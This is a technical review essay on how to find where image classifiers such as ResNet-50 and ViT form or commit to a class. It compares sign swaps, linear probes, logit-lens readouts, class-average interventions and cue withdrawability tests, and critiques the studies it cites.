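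The planted pathways help settle part of the dispute. When Liu and Chen trained the search on the he-or-she task with one of the first three kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100% of its successes depended on the planted route. So a search will use a hidden pathway if that is the easiest way to produce the required output. When the natural signal was strong, as on GPT-2's is-or-are task, the share was only 0.2 to 7%. The low rates in most unmodified models support Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often this happens in practice, though the Qwen result may be an exception.

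#### A search that can find anything

Distributed alignment search can only rotate the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed instead, one can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task, under certain conditions. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

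The proof shows only that a suitable transformation exists, and that transformation might fit the known examples but fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible transformations and tested them on held-out examples. In language models with random weights, which could not do the name task, the swaps gave the predicted output 100% of the time. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model. A success rate therefore means little without a limit on how flexible the transformations may be.

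### What a fixed sign swap avoids

The concern that Sutter and colleagues raise hardly applies to a sign swap, which uses the same formula for every pair and learns no directions. Yıldırım chose between a few splits and moved the ResNet-50 swap to a different site after the first failed, but this search is tiny compared with learning thousands of numbers.

The mixed state can still be unnatural. Suppose the first of three activations always equals the sum of the other two. Image A gives (3, 2, 1) and image B gives (−1, 1, −2). Combining A's sizes with B's signs gives (−3, 2, −1), where the first activation is 4 less than the sum of the others. Adding a multiple of this difference to the "car" score would leave the score of every photograph unchanged, because the difference is zero for all of them, but it could change the mixed state's score by any amount. Normal behaviour on photographs therefore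 doesn't limit how the network might respond to this state.

A high follow rate makes it unlikely that mixed states trigger arbitrary pathways, since that would spread the outputs over many classes and B's class would not win in 91% of cases. But mixed states can also trigger a pathway that responds consistently to the signs, as unit Q did when it turned every dog with a car's signs into a "car". The follow rate therefore supports the claim that B's signs control the output of mixed states, but it is much weaker evidence that the network classifies photographs by the same route.

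A modified swap would remove one source of unnatural states. It would take each unit's size from a random photograph in which that unit has the same sign as in B, rather than taking all sizes from A. Each activation would then have a value that occurs naturally, although the combination of values might still be unnatural. In the example with units P and Q, this gives a state near (−1, −3), so P becomes active and Q stays silent.

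## Class information that is present, readable or used

If the first four premises hold at some layer, B's signs are enough to make the network output B's class through its ordinary computation. The fifth premise is that the network has therefore formed the class at that layer. The input is a counterexample to this fifth premise. Replacing all of photograph A's pixels with B's makes the network output B's class as often as it classifies B correctly, but no network has formed a class before its first layer has run.

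### A sufficient component in the pixels

Partial swaps can succeed at the input, as this complete swap does. When Yıldırım exchanged only the Fourier phases of the photographs, the output followed the phase donor in about 14% of cases. The figure was 34% for the ViT that Kim, Kim and Lee tested. These swaps took place before the network had processed the images, so a component can be sufficient to determine the output without containing a formed class.

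A small network takes this to the limit. Its input is two pixels, each positive or negative, and its classes are "same" (the pixels have the same sign) and "different". The network has learned to ignore the pixels' sizes and passes on only their signs, s₁ and s₂, as +1 or −1. It then computes

u = ReLU(s₁ + s₂)

v = ReLU(−s₁ − s₂)

m = u + v

The result m is 2 if the signs match and 0 if they don't, and the network outputs "same" if m is greater than 1.

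Image A, with the pixels (3, 1), gives "same", and image B, with (2, −5), gives "different". Combining A's sizes with B's signs gives (3, −1), for which the output is "different". For every pair of images, swapping the pixel signs in this way gives B's output. The mixed state is not a copy of B, since its cosine with B is only 0.65, and it is a natural state if every combination of sizes can occur with every combination of signs. The first four premises therefore hold for the raw pixels, even though the network has not yet compared the two signs to determine the class.

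Information theory leads to the same conclusion. Each layer receives only what the previous layer passes on, so no layer can add information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, express this with the mutual information I, which measures how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the class:

I(class; later layer) ≤ I(class; earlier layer)

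The pixels contain at least as much information about the class as any later layer, so finding class information in a layer doesn't show that the class forms there. Depth changes how easy the information is to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains no less information, but a person couldn't use it to recognize the lion quickly.

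### Three properties

Three statements about a set of activations are easy to confuse:

- The activations *determine* the class. The remaining layers output the right class from them, whichever image supplies the rest of the state. Swaps test this.
- The class is *readable* from the activations. Some linear classifier gives the right answer.
- Later layers *use* the activations. Changing them while the rest of the state stays the same can change the output.

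Information can be present and readable in a unit without being used. Suppose the two-pixel network also has a unit that copies m, but the next layer multiplies that unit's output by zero.

| Activations | Determine the class | Class is readable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels' signs | yes | no | yes |
| One pixel's sign | no | no | yes |
| m | yes | yes | yes |
| The copy of m | no | yes | no |

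The class is not readable from the two signs because no linear classifier gets more than three of the four sign patterns right.

A network has formed a class, in the ordinary sense, once the class is readable at some layer and later layers use it in that readable form. A successful sign swap shows that the signs determine the class and that later layers use the signs, but not that the class is readable. Even if a linear classifier also succeeds at that layer, the network may not have formed the class there. The layer might contain both the pixels' signs and the unused copy of m. The swap would then succeed because of the signs and the classifier because of the copy, while later layers would still have to compute the class from the signs.

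#### A trained network with an unused copy

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built such a copy into trained networks. Each image shows three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The network's task is to determine whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the images used for observation, large digits have reddish ink and small ones greenish ink, so a network can get every answer right by using colour.

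In the ordinary version, a single unit encodes the pointer's colour, and a router reads this unit to select the left or right digit. In three "bypass" networks, the unit still encodes the colour, but the router gets it from a separate set of layers. The unit's value matches the router's choice on every observed image, so an observer could use it to predict which digit the network will select. However, setting the unit to a different value does not change the output, even though the output depends on the pointer's colour.

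Khanzadeh and colleagues used these networks to test an automatic procedure for choosing experiments, which keeps a set of candidate explanations and runs only interventions for which the candidates predict different results. Every candidate included the assumption that the router reads the unit, so the procedure never tested it. When the procedure could intervene on the unit and make fairly large changes, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee about the network's behaviour. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these errors. Similarly, a swap that only compares signs with sizes can't reveal that a layer contains no formed class yet, because both possible answers depend on there being one.

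### Measuring readability with linear probes

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 and compared them to thermometers, because they take measurements without affecting the network. For the activations h at some layer, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to predict the labels, while the network's weights stay fixed. The table gives the probes' errors on new photographs for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes.

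| Probe reads | Error |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 99% |
| Block 1 | 94% |
| Block 4 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 76% |
| Block 10 | 67% |
| Block 13 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 31% |

The error falls at almost every block, and no single block lowers it by more than about 10 points. By this measure, the class does not appear at any one layer.

Alain and Bengio averaged each feature map over its locations to keep their probes small, so the probes read only the channel means, which are also what Yıldırım's DC swap exchanges. At block 10, a probe using only these means correctly classifies about a third of the photographs among 1,000 classes, while the DC swap has no effect until the last few blocks. The channel means therefore contain readable class information well before swapping them affects the output. The two experiments may have used different trained copies of ResNet-50, but the gap is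 large.

The averaging also explains the poor result for pixels, since it reduces a photograph to its mean red, green and blue values. A low probe score can therefore result from the probe's limited input.

A high probe score does not show that the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio also attached probes to a small network for handwritten digits before training it. A probe on the pixels misclassified 8% of new digits, and probes on the randomly initialized layers reduced this to 2%, mostly because of the first ReLU. Readability can therefore increase with depth even in an untrained network.

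### Applying the final classifier early

A probe learns its own weights, so it may rely on differences that later layers do not use. One can instead apply the network's own final linear layer to earlier activations, a method known as the logit lens in work on language models. This method is easy to use in a vision transformer because each token has the same number of entries at every depth.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, did this for every token and block of several vision transformers. They scored each token from 0 to 1, with higher scores where the correct class ranked higher. Average scores rose with depth for both patch tokens and the class token. After the last block of ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first in 67% of patch tokens. Patch tokens can no longer affect the output at that point,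 so the class is readable in many of them but unused.

Vilas and colleagues also tested whether probe scores identify the tokens that matter to the network's accuracy. They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer of ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, with ten examples per class. They removed tokens in order of their probe scores and measured the network's accuracy. If the scores reflected which tokens the network uses, removing the highest-scoring tokens first should have reduced accuracy the most. The probes often identified the class more accurately than the final classifier did, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered.

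A ranking based on the final classifier predicted this much better. That ranking used how much the class token would move towards the correct class if it attended more to a given patch, not just how well each token matched the correct class. This is already an estimate of a causal effect, which may explain the better result.

The final classifier can also miss class information that earlier layers encode differently. If a later block rotates the activations before the readout, the class may be readable in an earlier layer with weights different from the classifier's. A low score from the final classifier is therefore weaker evidence that the information is absent than a low score from a well-trained probe.

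Here too, the layer identified depends on the rule used to choose it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the final classifier to ViT-B/16's class token at each layer and recorded the first layer at which the correct class ranked first. Further training on heavily blurred photographs raised accuracy on such photographs from 65% to 75% and made the correct class rank first at an earlier layer on average. But a class that ranks first at one layer may not do so at the next. They also included only photographs for which the correct class ranked first at some layer, so the averages before and after the further training may cover different photographs.

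### What ViT's first block can contain

Yıldırım suggests that ViT can commit to a sign code in its first block because the class token can carry such a code from the start. But that token contains no information about B when it enters the first block, so the earliest effects depend on the patch tokens.

Vilas and colleagues tested whether patch tokens in ViT-B/32 can represent the class without information from one another. Normally, the correct class ranked first in 61% of patch tokens after the last block. When they stopped patch tokens from exchanging information, this fell to 0.12%. Some of the drop may come from the disruption itself, since the network never trained without this exchange. The result still suggests that a patch token needs information from other patches to represent the class, and the first block allows only one round of exchange. Blocking the flow of information from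 the class token to the patch tokens made no difference, so patch tokens do not get the class from it.

The early part of the sign curve therefore does not show that the class is readable in B's signs. "Commits" is an even stronger claim, since it suggests that later evidence can no longer change the answer.

The experiment could also apply the final classifier to each mixed state immediately, as well as letting the remaining blocks run. Suppose the output follows B in half of the cases when the swap is made at block 2, but the immediate readout doesn't favour B until block 9. Most of the processing that identifies B would then happen in the blocks in between. Probes trained on the signs alone could test whether the class was stored in directions that the final classifier missed.

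### A transformer that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* makes the most direct comparison of readability and use in a vision transformer, using a counting task. The network was a 12-layer ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet and then on 750 artificial images, each with one to ten black shapes. Each shape was a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. The network learned to count the shapes with 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

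The main experiments used pairs of images, one containing objects A and B and the other containing only A. The table shows six ways of moving activations from one run into the same layer of the other, and where each one changed the answer.

| Activations moved | Source → target | Answer | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | two objects → one | 1 becomes 2 | early |
| Empty patches where B would be | one → two | 2 becomes 1 | early |
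| Object A | two → one | 1 becomes 2 | middle |
| Object A | one → two | 2 becomes 1 | middle |
| Class token | two → one | 1 becomes 2 | final |
| Class token | one → two | 2 becomes 1 | final |

The first two results are expected. In early layers, tokens mostly encode their own patches, so moving an object's token adds the object and moving an empty patch's token removes it. The results for object A are more surprising, because A is in the same place in both images. By the middle layers, its token must also contain information about the rest of the image.

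Linear probes then measured how well the total count could be read from a single token at each layer. In the early layers, they did badly on every kind of token.

| | Object tokens affect the answer | Count readable from an object token | Class token affects the answer | Count readable from class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | yes | poorly | no | poorly |
| Middle layers | yes | still weakly, but improving | no | over 90% |
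| Final layers | no | over 90% | yes | over 90% |

In the middle layers, the count is hard to read from the tokens that change the answer when swapped. It is readable from the class token well before swapping that token has a decisive effect. In the final layers, the count is readable from the object tokens, but the network no longer uses it there. Someone who used only probes would therefore place the count in the class token too early, and would not see that the network had stopped using the object tokens.

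Tests with larger groups of objects show that later layers use the middle-layer tokens, but that these tokens do not determine the count. In one test, the source image contained a rectangle and three squares, and the target image contained only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's activations changed the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 7 to 9, but never to 4. Moving one square's token as well gave 3 in layers 7 and 8, 2 in layer 9 and 1 from layer 10 on. Moving two squares' tokens along with the rectangle's never gave 4 either.

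#### Why the two measures disagree

The paper's tentative explanation is that, in the middle layers, attention is still transferring information from the objects into the class token. The token already contains a good estimate of the count, but if an experimenter replaces the token, later layers write the original image's count into it again. This transfer is over by the final layers.

The weak probe results for object tokens may also have a simpler cause. Each probe used a single token, whereas attention can combine many. If 16 tokens each contained the count plus independent noise, averaging them would cut the noise to a quarter, so the count could be hard to read from any one token but easy to read from all of them together. The training set was also small for probes with 768 inputs.

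The lack of effect in the middle layers also does not prove that the class token's count is useless there. The count may contribute to the answer, but what the object tokens add later may outweigh it. One could test this by replacing the class token and then blocking all further attention from it to the patches. If the answer then followed the source image, the class token's count would have been usable in those layers.

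The study covers one trained network and 20 pairs of images. Counting also depends unusually heavily on the whole image, since no single patch can show how many shapes there are, whereas a patch with a dog's face may be enough to identify a dog. The layers at which the count moves from one kind of token to another are therefore weak evidence of where ViT-B/16 forms an object class. The finding that probes and interventions can point to different tokens at the same depth is more likely to apply to object classes too.

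### Moving only the answer

B's signs contain much more than B's class. They also record its pose, its background and the shapes from which later layers can work out what it is. A better test of formation would transfer only the part of the activations that varies with the class. A class-average intervention attempts this. To change class a into class a′, it computes

h̃ = h + μ(a′) − μ(a)

where μ(a) is the average of the activations at that layer over many inputs of class a. Details that differ from one input to the next mostly cancel in the average.

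In the two-pixel network, this intervention gives the right result in every case where the other methods gave misleading results. If positive and negative pixels are equally common in both classes, the average "same" image and the average "different" image are identical, so the intervention adds zero at the pixels and the output doesn't change. At m, it turns a 2 into a 0 and changes the output. Applying it to the unused copy changes only that copy. The averages of real photographs wouldn't cancel so exactly, but adding the difference between the average car photo and the average dog photo to a photo of a dog would probably leave the dog recognisable.

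In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) used this method in a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with added weights trained for arithmetic. At each step, the model receives a picture of three cells, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs the result for that column. Mohsenvand shifted the activations towards a randomly chosen wrong answer in 80 addition steps and 80 multiplication steps, and counted how often the model gave that answer.

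| Intervention after layer | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or earlier | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 19 | 38 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 20 | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

For addition, the change is more gradual, with 31 successes already after layer 18.

Applying the model's final classifier to earlier layers gives nearly the same depths. The correct answer ranks first and stays there from a median depth of 19 for addition and 20 for multiplication. Up to layer 15, it ranks first in at most 13% of cases. The answer thus becomes readable at about the depth where changing it starts to control the output, and formation requires this combination. Mohsenvand concludes that the model determines the digit in layer 20, with earlier layers starting the process for addition.

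This conclusion goes slightly too far, because the intervention changes only one position in the model's input sequence. That position holds an equals sign, which is the same in every problem, and the digits enter at other positions. Before the first layer, all class averages at the equals sign are therefore identical, and the intervention adds zero. The model could work out the answer at the positions of the picture and copy it to the equals sign in layer 20, and the results would look the same. The results show when the answer reaches the position that produces the output, which may be later than when the model computes it.

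A version for ViT-B/16 could avoid this problem by changing all 197 tokens. ImageNet-100 has enough training photographs per class to estimate an average for each token at each block. One would add the difference between the "car" and "dog" averages to the states of dog photographs and record how often the output becomes "car". If this worked only from block 8, while the sign swap already worked at block 2, the early signs would contain evidence for the class but not yet the class itself. The altered states would still need the checks for hidden pathways.

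### When later layers overwrite a change

An intervention on a readable property can also fail because later layers compute the property again. *From Edges to Depth* measured this for the distance between the camera and the surface shown in each patch. A linear probe at each layer of a ViT-B/16 learned a direction that tracks distance. For 20 pairs of photographs with very different distances, the study replaced only the component along this direction, one of 768 dimensions. It then measured how much of the change remained in the outputs of the probes at later layers.

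| Changed at | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Layer 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Layer 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| Layer 11 | 48% | – | – | 48% |

If later layers recompute distance, as the paper concludes, they may also recompute classes. A class could then be readable at one layer but corrected by later layers using other evidence. A class-average intervention at that layer would fail even though the class was present.

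However, the probes might show a decline even if no layer overwrote anything. Each layer has its own probe, and the directions can differ. If the residual connection carries a change of size δ along direction w₁ forward intact, a probe with direction w₂ registers only

δ · cos(w₁, w₂)

when both probes have the same scale. With a cosine of 0.12 between the directions at layers 1 and 2, the probe would register 12% of the change, exactly as observed. Reporting the cosines between the probes' directions would show how much of the decline is left for overwriting to explain.

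The experiment also measures the effect on probes, not on the network's class scores. Removing the probe's direction raised the probe's error by 49 to 165%, while removing random directions raised it by less than 1% in most layers. This confirms that the probe depends on its own direction but, as the paper acknowledges, does not show that the network uses distance to classify anything. Studying class formation this way would require changing a class direction at each layer and tracing the effect to the output.

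## Commitment as the point after which evidence cannot be withdrawn

Even if a class is readable at some layer, later layers may still change it based on other evidence. Under a stricter definition, a network has committed to a piece of evidence at a layer if that evidence can no longer be removed, meaning that replacing the activations where it entered no longer changes the decision.

The follow rate instead measures what is enough to impose a class. Unlike a sign swap, a withdrawal test replaces both the signs and sizes of activations, but only in one region, and with those from a nearly identical photograph. The two tests can give different results at the same layer. Suppose a network recognises a duck partly by the pond around it. Near the output, swapping in the duck photo's signs may make the network classify almost any photograph as a duck, while replacing the pond's activations has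 no effect because the pond has already influenced activations outside that region.

### Removing a cue layer by layer

Wang and Lu carried out this test in *Inference Dynamics*. Their two main datasets contain misleading cues in known positions. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds on photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background, so a network can do well by relying on the background. UrbanCars shows city cars and country cars with two misleading cues, the background and a second object, and each matches the car 95% of the time.

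Each image x is paired with a matched image x₀ that lacks the cue. In Waterbirds, x₀ keeps the bird's exact pixels but replaces a water background with land, or land with water. In UrbanCars, either the background is replaced or the second object is removed. A pair is kept only if the change lowers the score z of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.

At each layer l, they replaced the activations in the cue's region with those from x₀, ran the remaining layers and recorded the new score z_l. The *withdrawability* of the cue is

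W_l = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x₀))

For example, suppose "waterbird" scores 6 on water and 2 on land. If replacing the background's activations at an early layer lowers the score from 6 to 3, withdrawability is 3/4, or 0.75. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.5, withdrawability is 0.5/4, or 0.125.

A second quantity, *locality*, measures where the two images' activations differ. If d_l(u) is the length of the difference at location or token u, and R is the cue's region, then

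L_l = (sum of d_l(u) over R) / (sum of d_l(u) over all locations and tokens)

Evidence *lock-in* begins at the first of three consecutive layers where withdrawability is 0.20 or less. The region includes every location that is at least a quarter covered by the cue, but never the class token.

### When the region loses control

The table shows the share of pairs with lock-in and the median depth at which it occurs, where 0 is the first tested layer and 1 is the last. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in different environments, and ImageNet-9 contains photographs with swapped backgrounds.

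| Dataset | ResNet-50: lock-in | Depth | ViT-B/16: lock-in | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 0.61 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | 86.2% | 0.66 | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| Spawrious | 85.7% | 0.64 | 88.9% | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-9 | 83.8% | 0.67 | 87.1% | 0.63 |

On Waterbirds, the background typically stops controlling the prediction around the tenth of 16 blocks in ResNet-50 and the seventh of 12 in ViT-B/16. As a fraction of depth, the two networks differ by only 0.04 on every dataset. In the sign swaps, by contrast, ViT responded from the first block and ResNet-50 only in the last few. The comparison with the sign swaps is loose, because Wang and Lu trained their networks further on each main dataset and studied mostly backgrounds. Still, it does not support the idea that ViT generally settles on a class much earlier.

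The exact depth depends on the threshold. Across the two main datasets, the median depth is 0.62 at a threshold of 0.20, but 0.69 at 0.10 and 0.56 at 0.30. This range is three times as wide as the gap between the networks.

If the final layer of ViT-B/16 reads only the class token, the architecture also forces withdrawability to end at zero, for the same reason that the phase curve for patch tokens dips. Only the depth at which it falls is then informative. However, the reported shares don't quite fit this. Withdrawability never fell below the threshold in an average of 6.8% of pairs across the four main combinations of dataset and network. The four percentages therefore sum to 27.2, but the percentages of pairs without lock-in for the two ResNet-50 combinations sum to only 23.0. Some of the pairs that stayed above the threshold must therefore come from ViT, where they should be impossible.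 Either this ViT reads more than its class token or the sorting of pairs contains an error.

In 80 to 89% of the main pairs where both locality and withdrawability dropped, locality had fallen to half its initial value before lock-in. Wang and Lu interpret this as the cue's information spreading out while its original region still controls the decision.

For large backgrounds, locality would not drop this far even if the difference between the two images spread evenly across all tokens. Suppose a bird covers 39 of ViT's 196 patches and the background covers the other 157. With an equal difference at every token, including the class token, locality would still be 157/197, or 0.80. For it to fall to 0.5, the bird's tokens and the class token would have to differ about four times as much, on average, as the background's tokens. Reporting locality relative to the region's share of the tokens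 would make the drop easier to interpret.

### Sham edits, larger regions and other backgrounds

Any edit to a picture could disturb the network, so Wang and Lu also replaced backgrounds with others of the same kind, such as water with different water. Neither this nor replacing random regions of the same size outside the cue reproduced the pattern of early control followed by lock-in. Replacing neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect. The random regions are a weaker control for backgrounds than for small objects, because a background that fills more than half of the picture leaves no room for a region of equal size outside it. Wang and Lu left such pairs out of this comparison.

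Enlarging the replaced region by one, two or four rings of locations made lock-in happen later, but it remained common. The depth of lock-in therefore depends on both the region replaced and the network.

Finally, they compared two ways of choosing the new background for the same image. Across 2,312 images, the two lock-in depths had a rank correlation of 0.79, so images that locked in early with one background tended to do so with the other. But the median disagreement was 0.11, which is nearly two blocks in ResNet-50. The depth for any single image is therefore rough, because the middle half of images in each main setting covers a range only about 0.15 to 0.18 wide.

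### Repairs before and after lock-in

If lock-in marks a real boundary, correcting the cue's region should work better before lock-in than after. To test this, Wang and Lu trained a small added network to fill in that region from its surroundings, as if the cue had never been there. They applied this repair to the test images at every layer. The remaining effect in the table is the distance between the repaired output and the output for the cue-free image, as a share of the distance before the repair.

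| Repair made | Correct answers | Remaining effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before lock-in | 94.5% | 0.13 |
| One layer before | 94.1% | 0.15 |
| At lock-in | 91.8% | 0.22 |
| One layer after | 89.2% | 0.30 |
| Two layers after | 87.9% | 0.36 |
| Three or more layers after | 87.1% | 0.41 |

The best repair came before lock-in for 83 to 91% of images. Choosing a layer at random would give roughly 60%, since about that share of the layers lies before lock-in. In the hardest group of images, such as waterbirds on land, accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher with the best early repair than with the best late one.

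Part of this advantage may come from how the repair network was trained. Each training image was used only at a layer before lock-in, so the network had less training on late layers and on the states that arise there after lock-in. Training it equally at all layers would show how much of the decline remains.

At the lock-in layer, inserting the exact cue-free activations recovers at most 20% of the score change, by definition. Yet in the table, the learned repair, which changes the same region, leaves only 0.22 of the cue's effect on the output. Some of the difference may arise because withdrawability tracks one class score, while the other measure tracks all of them. But the repair network was also trained to match the cue-free output, so it may have learned activations that push the output toward the cue-free answer instead of restoring what the region would have contained. In that case,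 the region can still control the decision after lock-in, but only through activations that a real image would not produce there.

### Spread evidence or a final decision

A region can lose control of a decision that is still open because its information has moved elsewhere. Wang and Lu acknowledge this and define lock-in only as a loss of control from the original region. A complete swap with x₀ would give a withdrawability of 1 at every depth, so no layer is beyond withdrawal in an absolute sense.

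After the last block of ResNet-50, average pooling and the final linear layer add up contributions from the 49 locations, so the withdrawability of a region and that of all other locations sum to exactly 1. If the background's locations account for 0.15, the bird's account for 0.85. When a region has low withdrawability at this site, the evidence must therefore have moved to other locations.

Several studies have observed information about an object spreading to tokens outside it. In a task about the order of coloured squares, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that replacing the squares' tokens reliably changed the model's answer only when strips of background were replaced too. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) swapped tokens between nearly identical charts. In deeper layers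 of the vision encoder, the tokens containing data points lost influence relative to all tokens together, while the influence of the other tokens stayed about the same or grew. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that background patches often resemble the class token more than the object's patches do, although removing many of them from the picture barely affects accuracy. This suggests that information about the object has spread into the background.

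A place in the network can also hold enough information to determine the answer and still seem to have no control over it, because other copies of the evidence can mask its effect. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced a picture with noise but inserted the text tokens' activations from a run with the original picture. The model still answered correctly in at least 81.9% of cases. When a second real picture was used instead of noise, the same kind of insertion did not override it.

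#### A test that separates the two

To distinguish evidence that has spread from a final decision, one can replace both the region and the places its information has moved to. In the example of the duck on the pond, suppose removing the pond lowers the "duck" score by 4 points. The table uses invented numbers to divide this effect among three parts of a ViT, assuming their contributions add up.

| After block | Pond's patches | Other patches | Class token | W, pond only | W, all patches |
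|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

After block 8, replacing only the pond's own patches changes little, but replacing all patches still removes three quarters of the effect. The evidence has spread to other patches, and most of it has not yet reached the class token. After block 11, even replacing every patch changes little. The class is then as close to fixed as the architecture allows, because only a change to the class token could still reverse it.

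Contributions interact in a real network, so the experiment has to measure them. The researcher would first use one cue-free background to find the tokens outside the region whose replacement changes the score most. The researcher would then use a second background to replace the region plus a growing number of these tokens, and compare the result with replacing the region plus the same number of random tokens. The last step replaces all 196 patch tokens and keeps only the class token. Wang and Lu's enlarged regions are not an equivalent test, because they follow the picture's geometry, while attention can move information to any token.

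A complete swap can serve as a check on the code. For example, *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires a full restoration at the first suitable layer to reproduce the original answer.

### Inserting and restoring regions

Two other methods from 2026 also move activations region by region, but neither measures commitment. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) ranks image patches by importance. The method runs a vision transformer on a blank image, inserts one patch's activations from a real photograph at every block from the first up to a cutoff, and records the score of the photograph's class. Inserting the patch with its immediate neighbours, a 3 by 3 square, worked better than inserting the patch alone, which again suggests that information spreads.

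They tested each ranking by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from the photograph, or restoring them to a blurred version, and tracking the class score. In four large transformers, the rankings were best with a cutoff in the middle layers, and the cutoff they chose was two thirds of the depth. Up to the middle layers, attention within an object increasingly outweighs attention to its surroundings. After that, the patches' activations mix object and background, so they carry less information about any one place.

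Two thirds is close to the depth of lock-in, but this is weak evidence of a shared boundary. The insertion covers a whole range of blocks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one depth. A blank image also offers no competing evidence, so this test, like the follow rate, measures what is enough to raise a class's score. The method's advantage over deleting patches from the picture also depends on the architecture. It was about 20 points on the combined score for ViT-L/16 but only about 2 for ResNet-50.

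Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look*, started from damaged pictures instead. They added noise to an image and restored one token's original activations at one layer of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The recovered share of the score is

Γ = (s_restored − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy)

Γ has the same form as withdrawability, but it measures what one token can restore rather than what removing a region can undo. Across 100 images, Γ correlated only weakly (0.062) with the token's overlap with the object named in the text. The correlation was low at every layer, rising slightly in the later ones. It was similarly low in larger vision-language models, between about −0.02 and 0.09.

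If evidence starts at the object and then spreads, the correlation should start high and fall. But the measure of overlap makes this hard to detect. Kumar S and colleagues divided the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover together. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. One of their examples of a badly placed token has an overlap of 0.049, so it may also lie entirely inside the box. Other influential tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence of spreading. Measuring the share of each patch that lies inside the box would show more clearly how the location of the evidence changes with depth.

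### One photograph, three layers

Even for a single photograph, the follow rate, a linear probe and withdrawability can each identify a different layer. As an example, we use the earlier photo of a duck on a pond and a hypothetical ViT with 12 blocks and 100 classes. For the follow rate, we combine the duck photo's signs with the sizes from many other photographs. The probe takes all tokens as input and outputs the probability of "duck".

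| After block | Follow rate | Probe's probability of "duck" | Withdrawability of the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 2% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 55% | 4% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 72% | 12% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 78% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 7 | 82% | 34% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 85% | 70% | 0.05 |

The follow rate first exceeds one half at block 3, so from that depth the evidence from the duck photo is usually enough for the remaining blocks to output "duck". The activations there may still encode only feathers, outlines and water, from which nine more blocks can compute the class.

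If commitment is the point after which evidence cannot be withdrawn, it happens at block 6, where lock-in begins. Up to block 5, changing only the pond's tokens can remove much of the pond's influence. By block 6, attention has carried most of that influence to the duck's tokens and the class token.

The probe first gives "duck" a probability above one half at block 8. This shows where a linear classifier can read the class, but not whether the pond still influences the answer. Wang and Lu found that a cue can affect the output even when a linear probe can't detect it. When they removed the linearly readable information about a cue from its region, a probe's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50.9%, about chance, but 28% of the cue's effect on the output remained.

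In this example, the pond's region stops controlling the answer two blocks before the class is readable, so lock-in can't mean that "duck" is already fixed as the answer. Replacing all patch tokens might still change the answer at block 9, in which case the answer would not be fixed even after the layers identified by all three measures.
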